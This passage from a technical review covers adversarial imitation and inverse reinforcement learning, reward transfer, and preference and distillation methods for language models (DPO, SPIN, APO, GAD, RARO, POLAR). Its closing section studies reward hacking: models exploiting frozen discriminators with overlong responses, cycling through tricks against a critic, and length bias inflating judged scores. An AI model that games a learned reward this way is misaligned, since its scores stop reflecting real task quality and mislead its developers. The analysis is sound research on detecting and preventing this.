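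So even full attempts can be ranked in the wrong order if they start in different states, as they do when the window moves between attempts. An attempt that earns 2 points from a start where V is 2.28 scores −0.28. Another that earns only 0.9 from a harder start, where V is 1, scores −0.1 and ranks higher. In a random environment, luck causes further errors because the log-probability measures the quality of the choice, not its outcome.

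Some of these differences may match human judgement. Many people would prefer the move to the left because it heads for the handle. If people judge by regret, as some evidence suggests, a score that compares each move with the alternatives may predict their labels better than the true reward does.

The log-probability is still a poor reward to use in a different environment. Suppose we freeze the values in the second table and then put the window on the right, so that moving right now leads to the handle. Under the true reward, the best plan is to go right and push, which earns 3 points. Under the frozen values, this plan scores −1.63, while going left and then taking any action scores −0.92. A new agent that maximises the frozen reward therefore goes left and never touches the window. The same frozen reward would have trained it correctly in the original environment, so it passes the retraining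 test but fails the transfer test.

The log-probability also becomes less useful as the expert becomes more consistent. An expert that always takes the best action gives every mistake a probability of zero, so every mistake has a log-probability of minus infinity, which doesn't show which mistakes are worse. Preference labels on the agent's own mistakes could supply that ranking.

### A head start for adversarial imitation

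Xu and colleagues used the log-probability to solve a problem that Orsini and colleagues had also found, which is that starting the agent as a clone of the expert barely reduces the practice it needs. The new analysis bounds the agent's shortfall from the expert with separate terms for errors in the initial policy and in the initial reward. Cloning reduces the first term but not the second, because the reward still starts out random.

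The initial reward can be any shaped version of the true reward, because shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and so preserves the differences between policies. CoPT-AIL therefore clones the expert, uses a copy of the clone's log-probability as the initial reward, and then runs ordinary adversarial training. It requires demonstrations and an environment, but no preference labels.

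In theory, the bound on the error from the initial reward shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrated trajectories. The bound also contains the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. This ratio can be very large if the clone drifts into states that the expert almost never reaches.

CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as the best earlier methods on all eight DMControl tasks that Xu and colleagues tried, with three runs per task. On four of them, it came close to expert performance with far less training. When only the policy was initialized by cloning, learning was about as fast as from scratch, and it was unstable on two tasks. These results are good evidence that the log-probability is a useful initial reward. But the reward keeps changing during training, so the experiments do not test whether a frozen version could train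 a new agent.

### Does AIRL's reward transfer?

AIRL is designed to pass the transfer test by separating the goal, g, from the shaping terms, h. Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under all the dynamics considered, where dynamics are the rules for how actions change the state. A state-only g has this property under the conditions described earlier. States are sufficiently connected if chains of links join them all, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. The guarantee would not cover the two-move window task, because the true reward there depends on the action as well as the state.

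Their experiments include some of the clearest transfer tests of an adversarial reward. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only g matched the true reward up to a constant, and a new agent trained on it acted optimally after the dynamics changed. An agent trained on a version of g that also depended on actions did little better than random. In a maze where the experimenters moved the wall, only agents trained on the state-only version reached the goal consistently.

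The hardest test disabled and shrank two legs of the simulated Ant. A new agent trained on AIRL's frozen reward learned to crawl forward and scored 130, compared with 316 for an agent trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned on the intact Ant scored −59. AIRL's reward clearly transferred, but it led to much lower performance than the true reward.

Later studies often found poor transfer, even when they replaced AIRL's original learning algorithm with SAC. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, a different group from those behind CAIL and PbAIL) attributes the poor transfer to SAC. In its tests, SAC imitated the expert better than PPO, but the reward it learned transferred badly. The paper recommends learning the reward with PPO and then training the new agent with SAC. Across three pairs of mazes and two altered Ants,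 this combination performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

Their explanation is that SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the reward that depends on the expert's policy. The proof assumes that the expert maximised return without an entropy bonus while the learner used one. If both used the same bonus, that term would disappear, so the theory shows the effect of a mismatch between expert and learner, not a general fault in SAC. The experimental result is still a warning for preference-based methods, because AILP, PAIL, PbAIL and rank-game all use SAC.

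The same paper replaces AIRL's connectivity condition with one about the matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other under the expert's policy. The rank of P − I, where I is the identity matrix, has to be one less than the number of states. This condition is not enough to identify the reward. It holds in a two-state environment where every action switches to the other state, but there the expert's choices don't affect the next state and so give no information about the reward. The error in the proof is that it averages over the expert's actions, which removes the differences in where actions lead, and the reward can be identified only from those differences.

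A follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), argues that the condition almost always holds in large environments, so failures must come from the learning algorithm. Its main argument treats the transition matrix P as a random matrix in which any state can lead directly to any other. A robot's next state is always close to its current one, so this assumption does not fit robots. Even if the condition did hold for robots, it would not guarantee transfer.

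### Learning from more than one environment

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the expert in several environments. In the two-move task, an expert that goes to whichever side the window is on shows that its reward depends on the handle. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two environments can be enough. If they differ sufficiently and a learned reward makes each environment's expert nearly optimal, that reward transfers to any other dynamics. The paper also shows that earlier conditions, which assumed perfect knowledge of the expert's policy, do not guarantee transfer from a finite set of demonstrations.

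In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses where the expert demonstrates. It tries each available environment in turn, then requests demonstrations where they would reveal most about the reward. This method matched the alternatives' quality of transfer with up to five times fewer demonstrations. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is much simpler than a reward represented by a neural network. Transfer remains difficult in general, and Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) describe it in *ConTraIRL* as unreliable for new combinations of dynamics and goals.

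All of this work on transfer uses only demonstrations. Preference labels could resolve an ambiguity that demonstrations in one environment cannot. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, demonstrations in one environment put no limit on the average reward of an action wherever the dynamics change. In the sticky-handle example, pushing a repaired handle that never jams would be worth 1 under one reward and 1,000 under the other. A teacher who compares a clip of the window opening with a clip of it jamming provides direct evidence about which reward is right.

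### Evidence from the methods that use preferences

The most direct evidence comes from PbAIL and concerns only ranking. Zhang and colleagues compared its learned returns with the true returns using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If 36 of the 45 pairs among ten trajectories are in the right order and the other 9 are in the wrong order, the correlation is 0.6.

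They took ten agents from early in each training run, recorded new trajectories with them and scored these with the learned reward. The agents had trained on the better of the two datasets, with 1,225 labels. The paper plots the correlations without listing the values, but the pattern is clear:

| Reward | Ant | Half Cheetah | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Ranked poorly | Not listed as a failure | Ranked poorly |
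| Labels and cloning | Better than labels only | Not discussed | Ranked poorly |
| PbAIL | Ranked well | Ranked well | Ranked well |

On Half Cheetah, the agent trained on labels alone scored 0.34, slightly below the 0.37 of its data, while PbAIL scored 0.69. A reward that ranks early behaviour acceptably may therefore still produce a poor agent.

PbAIL's good correlations are also weaker evidence of reward recovery than they seem. The reward had already been trained with virtual preferences on the same agent's earlier behaviour, so the new trajectories probably resembled its training data. The test covered only early agents, so it leaves out the harder case in which the agent surpasses the data and many virtual preferences are wrong. The paper also does not make clear whether one reward function scored all ten agents' trajectories or each agent's were scored by the reward from its own stage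 of training. If each agent had its own reward, a high correlation would not show that any one reward could rank all ten agents' trajectories.

Sikchi and colleagues found that rank-game's rewards were not reusable. This fits the theory for the basic game, in which the ideal reward is k/2 wherever the agent matches the expert. The reward-as-leader version adapted quickly to a heavier Hopper, but this does not contradict the finding, because the reward and policy both kept training after the change.

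No published experiment appears to have trained a new agent on a frozen reward that was learned adversarially from preferences, even in the original environment. *Residual Reward Models* comes close, but it learns the frozen, adversarial part of its reward from demonstrations alone.

The missing test could follow AIRL's maze and Ant experiments. For AILP, experimenters would have to freeze both the last policy and the discriminator, because the corrected reward depends on both. If that reward is close to the expert's log-probability, a new agent trained on it should succeed in the original task but often fail when the dynamics change, unless the labels have corrected the reward. PEBBLE's static reward, trained on the same labels, would be a natural comparison.

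## How has the idea been used to train language models?

In language model training, the prompt is the state, the response is the trajectory, and each token (a word or part of one) is an action. The demonstrations are responses that people or a stronger model wrote to the same prompts. Most methods give the finished response a single score, so they can also treat the whole response as one action.

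AILP's corrected reward is exact only if the agent and the expert reach each state equally often. Language models avoid this problem because their prompts come from a dataset, so the model doesn't affect how often each prompt appears. Practising is also simpler for a language model because it only has to write more responses, although this takes a lot of computing.

### Direct preference optimisation

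Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on preference labels, follows Christiano and colleagues' pipeline. It fits a reward model r to the labels, then trains the language model π to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

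In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed how to do without the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the known solution to this objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. DPO puts the log ratio in place of the reward and trains the language model directly on the labels:

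loss = −log σ( β log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

If β is 0.1, predicting a label with 73% confidence requires a reward gap of 1, so the odds between the two responses have to change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Spread over a response of 200 tokens, this is a change of about 5% per token.

DPO needs preference labels but no demonstrations. It has no adversary, because π_ref and the labelled responses stay the same throughout training.

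### SPIN: preferring the reference to one's own response

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) replaced DPO's preference labels with demonstrations. Its method, SPIN, starts with a model already trained to copy a dataset of reference responses, then repeats two steps.

1. The current model answers prompts from the dataset.
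2. A new model trains to prefer each reference response to the current model's own, then takes the current model's place.

In one SPIN example, the prompt is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The model gives exact percentages, while the reference response says that it has no current data and that buses have historically been the most popular choice. SPIN counts the reference response as better without asking anyone to compare the two, so the preference is virtual, like PbAIL's.

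Chen and colleagues derive the method from an adversarial game. A discriminator f learns to score reference responses above the current model's, using the same logistic loss as PbAIL's pairwise comparisons. The next model then maximises f minus λ times its KL divergence from the current model. This maximisation has the same solution as the RLHF objective, so f must equal λ log(π_new / π_current) plus a constant for each prompt, and one network can be both the discriminator and the next generator. Substituting this expression for f into the discriminator's loss gives DPO's loss, except that the reference response is always the preferred one and π_ref is the model from the previous round.

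The two-action example shows what λ does. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The dataset contains A 80% of the time, and the model initially gives A a probability of 50%. If training runs to completion in each round, the probability of A changes as follows.

| λ | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 50% | 94% |

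A small λ causes overshooting, as large updates do in other adversarial methods. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss reaches its optimum only when the model's responses follow the same distribution as the references, so in theory SPIN cannot surpass the references.

SPIN raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from a dataset the model had already learned to copy. Further training to copy that dataset had stopped helping or made the model worse. SPIN's result was comparable to that of a model trained with DPO on 62,000 additional preference pairs.

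### A reward model and a language model in turn

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) keeps both kinds of feedback and a separate reward model. The method, APO (not to be confused with Kang and Oh's APPO), responds to a weakness of RLHF. As the language model changes, its responses look less and less like the ones that people labelled, and the reward model becomes less reliable on them. APO updates the two models in turn in the game

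min over r, max over π:  E_π[r(x, y)] − E_gold[r(x, y)]

where the "gold" responses are demonstrations. This is the "largest gap" game again, with two constraints. The reward model's predictions have to stay close to the human labels, and the language model has to stay close to π_ref. For stability, the experiments replace the raw gap with a logistic loss, so the reward model minimises

−E[log σ(r(gold) − r(model's own))] − β₂ E[log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))]

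Zhang and colleagues later combined these two losses in PbAIL. The differences are in what each term compares and how much the method relies on it.

| Part of the method | PbAIL | APO |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of clips | Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses, with weight β₂ |
| Artificial comparisons | A stored step beats one of the agent's steps | A gold response beats the model's response to the same prompt |
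| Allowance for wrong comparisons | A learned reliability α for each pair | None |
| What restrains the agent | Entropy bonus | KL penalty towards π_ref |
| Reward network | Keeps training as the agent learns | Trains afresh each round |

The missing reliability term would matter if the language model's responses became better than the gold responses, because APO would still penalize them. This was unlikely in the experiments because GPT-4 wrote the gold responses and the models being trained were much weaker.

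The experiments used a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model was trained on about 20,000 labelled pairs, with one GPT-4 response for each prompt. Adding APO's first term raised its accuracy on held-out human labels from 63.0% to 67.1%. Without the human labels, accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above the 50% expected by chance, and the reward model was too poor to train a language model. Learning to recognise GPT-4's responses was therefore a weak substitute for learning which of two ordinary responses people prefer.

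APO's reward models also produced better language models with each of three training methods. With DPO, for example, the model's win rate against its starting version rose from 68.9% to 74.2%. But APO had the GPT-4 responses as extra data. When the experimenters continued training the reward model without them, its accuracy was only 63.5%, so most of the improvement came from that data rather than from longer training.

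### Adversarial distillation

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. If the teacher is a commercial product, the student's developers usually see only the text it produces. The standard approach is then behavioural cloning, which trains the student to reproduce the teacher's responses token by token.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) replaces cloning with an adversarial game called GAD. GAD needs a set of prompts with one teacher response each, but no human preference labels.

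1. **Warm up.** The student clones the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's responses above the student's. The discriminator begins as a copy of the student with an added output for the score.
2. **Train the student.** It writes eight responses to each prompt, and the discriminator scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely.
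3. **Update the discriminator.** It trains on pairs of teacher and student responses with the Bradley-Terry loss. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.

In theory, this pairwise loss leads to the same log density ratio as GAIL's loss, apart from a constant for each prompt, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. In practice, the pairwise loss worked better. The smallest student scored 48.9 with it and 47.9 with GAIL's loss. GAD did slightly worse than cloning when the discriminator was not warmed up. Giving the student a larger discriminator lowered its score.

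The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o scored the responses. The table gives scores and average response lengths in tokens on the main test set, where the teacher scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Score before | Score, cloning | Score, GAD | Length before | Length, cloning | Length, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
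| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

Every student scored higher with GAD than with cloning, and the largest scored slightly above its teacher. Human judges preferred GAD's responses more than half the time in almost all comparisons. On three test sets of unfamiliar prompts, cloning improved the students little or made them worse, while GAD still improved every student.

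Work in 2026 has focused on GAD's training procedure. *SODA* (2026) develops a "semi on-policy" alternative and lists the warm-up among GAD's requirements. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies converting discriminator scores into a training signal as the main difficulty. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 2.0 and four score 2.1, they receive values of −1 and 1, the same as if they had scored −5 and 5. Random noise in the discriminator can therefore influence the student as much as a real difference in quality.

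### Learning to reason from answers alone

Many datasets contain good answers without the reasoning behind them. Learning from them resembles imitation from states without actions, since the demonstration shows the outcome but not how to reach it. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; a different Cai from the one behind COMPILER) introduced RARO, which trains models on such data through an adversarial game. A model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A critic receives that answer and the expert's, unlabeled, and also reasons before guessing which is the expert's or declaring a tie. The same network serves as both the model and the critic.

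The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct choice and, on the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie, so it does best to declare a tie unless its chance of choosing correctly is above 55%. The model receives 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Without the tie option, the critic would have to guess at random once the answers were equally good, and the model would train on noise. In one experiment, the critic came to declare a tie about 70% of the time.

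RARO uses no preference labels. Cai and colleagues tested it on an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown), general mathematics (DeepMath) and poetry. The first two results columns cover copying the expert's answers and repeated rounds of DPO that always prefer the expert's answer, much as SPIN does. "Answer checker" is ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that marks each answer right or wrong.

| Task and measure | Copying | Repeated DPO, best round | RARO | Answer checker |
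|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B model, accuracy | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7B model, accuracy | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7B model, wins against the original poem | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, RARO came close to the method that used an answer checker. Repeated DPO did not improve on copying in any of the three rows, and on Countdown its accuracy fell from 40.4% after one round to 32.2% after three. SPIN's gains on a general chat dataset therefore may not extend to tasks where the demonstrations leave out the reasoning.

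The trained critic also raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4% when it chose among 16 of the model's answers in a knockout tournament. The critic had no expert answer to compare these with, so the result is better evidence than most of the robotics methods have provided that an adversarial reward can rank new behaviour.

### A discriminator for any pair of policies

GAD's discriminator learns to recognise one teacher, whereas *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a network called POLAR to judge whether any two responses came from the same model. During pre-training, one language model writes two continuations of a text and a second model writes another. POLAR learns to give the two continuations from the same model a higher score than a pair from different models, again with the Bradley-Terry loss. The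 larger version trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 models and training checkpoints, with no human labels.

A second stage does use human preferences. Annotators ranked three responses to each prompt, for about 150,000 examples, and POLAR learned to score the best response as closer to the second-best than to the worst. This stage raised the smaller version's average accuracy at predicting human preferences from 66.3% to 74.0%.

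POLAR then serves as a fixed reward model. It compares each response with a reference response from a stronger model and gives closer matches a higher reward. Dou and colleagues trained four language models this way, using references for 1.25 million prompts. The average score of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters across 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3. Training with the best conventional reward model in the comparison, which was ten times POLAR's size, raised the average to 49.6.

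The references account for part of this gain, but cloning them is not enough to produce it. On another model, InternLM3, cloning left the average unchanged at 56.4, while POLAR raised it to 63.2. Without pre-training, the same reward model raised it to 60.8.

### Does a discriminator that keeps learning resist reward hacking?

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task well. Because a learned reward is an approximation, a model that trains on it for long enough may find responses that score higher than they should. Ye and colleagues argue that a discriminator that keeps learning avoids this problem because it can adapt to the model's current behavior. The methods differ in whether the discriminator keeps learning.

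| Method | What the network compares | Does it keep learning? | Human preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Reference response and previous model's response | Every round | None |
| APO | GPT-4's response and the model's, plus labelled pairs | Every round | About 20,000 pairs |
| GAD | Teacher's and student's responses | Throughout training | None |
| RARO | Expert's and model's answers | Throughout training | None |
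| POLAR | Responses from the same or different models, then ranked responses | No | About 150,000 rankings |

Ye and colleagues tested the argument by freezing GAD's discriminator. They trained a student to clone the teacher, trained a discriminator on that student's responses, and then used the discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, about four times the teacher's average. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for the whole run of about 2,400 steps.

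This is good evidence that a discriminator should not be frozen, but a frozen discriminator is a weak baseline. As in the two-action example, an agent that maximises its output overshoots. If the teacher wrote long responses only slightly more often than the cloned student did, the student would learn to write long ones every time. GAD's experiment did not include a reward model trained on human preferences, which does not depend on one past version of the student in this way.

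When Dou and colleagues trained Llama with a conventional fixed reward model, InternLM2-Reward-7B, Llama's average score rose from 15.6 to 25.4 on general tasks, where another language model usually judges the responses, but fell from 70.7 to 59.2 on coding. Reward hacking could explain this pattern, although they did not examine the cause. Training with POLAR, which also stayed fixed, raised both averages, to 37.0 on general tasks and 72.1 on coding. A reward model can therefore stay fixed without causing this kind of decline, at least over a training run of this length.

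APO's experiments come closest to comparing a fixed preference reward with one that keeps learning. APO's lead over a fixed reward model grew over three rounds of one training method, which fine-tunes the language model on its own highest-scoring responses. But the reward model's accuracy rose by nearly four percentage points in the first round and by less than one in the next two, so most of the benefit came from adding GPT-4's responses at the start. The DPO result covers only one round, so it doesn't show the effect of continued updates.

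How the reward model is updated also matters. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* describes a version that kept training the previous round's reward model instead of starting afresh. This version produced the best language model in the second round, but the reward model's confidence in its predictions became less and less accurate, and in the third round it failed to train the language model.

RARO's experiments show another way continued learning can fail. A critic trained only on current answers can stop detecting earlier tricks, so the model can cycle through a set of tricks that each work again in turn. To prevent this, RARO draws half of the critic's comparisons from a store of all past answers. When the store was removed, the critic's performance swung widely after about 300 steps, and it eventually rated every comparison a tie. The 1.5B model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4% without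 the store, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 35.7% for copying. Even with the store, rewards fluctuated during training on poetry. Research on how to choose negative examples continues, as in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

Continued updates also did not remove GAD's bias toward longer responses. On the main test set, its students' responses were 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while cloned students' responses were close to the teacher's in length. An ideal discriminator would have penalised the extra length. The experimenters chose which version of each student to report partly by checking that its responses were not too long, which could have hidden worse cases.

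The extra length may also have raised the scores, since GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail. The three Qwen students wrote 94 to 120 more tokens with GAD than with cloning and gained 1.4 to 1.6 points, while the two Llama students wrote 43 to 75 more and gained about half a point. Five students from two families are too few to separate the effect of length from that of quality, and the human judges may also have favoured longer responses. Comparing responses of equal length would help separate the two effects.

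POLAR's score depends on the form of a response as well as its content. In one example, the prompt asks how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence with the correct answer. Repeating that sentence scores 0.7. A response that counts the letters first and reaches the same answer scores −6.5, and one that counts wrongly and gives the wrong answer scores −10.9. Dou and colleagues present the example as evidence that POLAR distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and it does. But it also scores correct answers much higher when they have the same form as the reference, and in this example showing the working lowers the score more than miscounting does.
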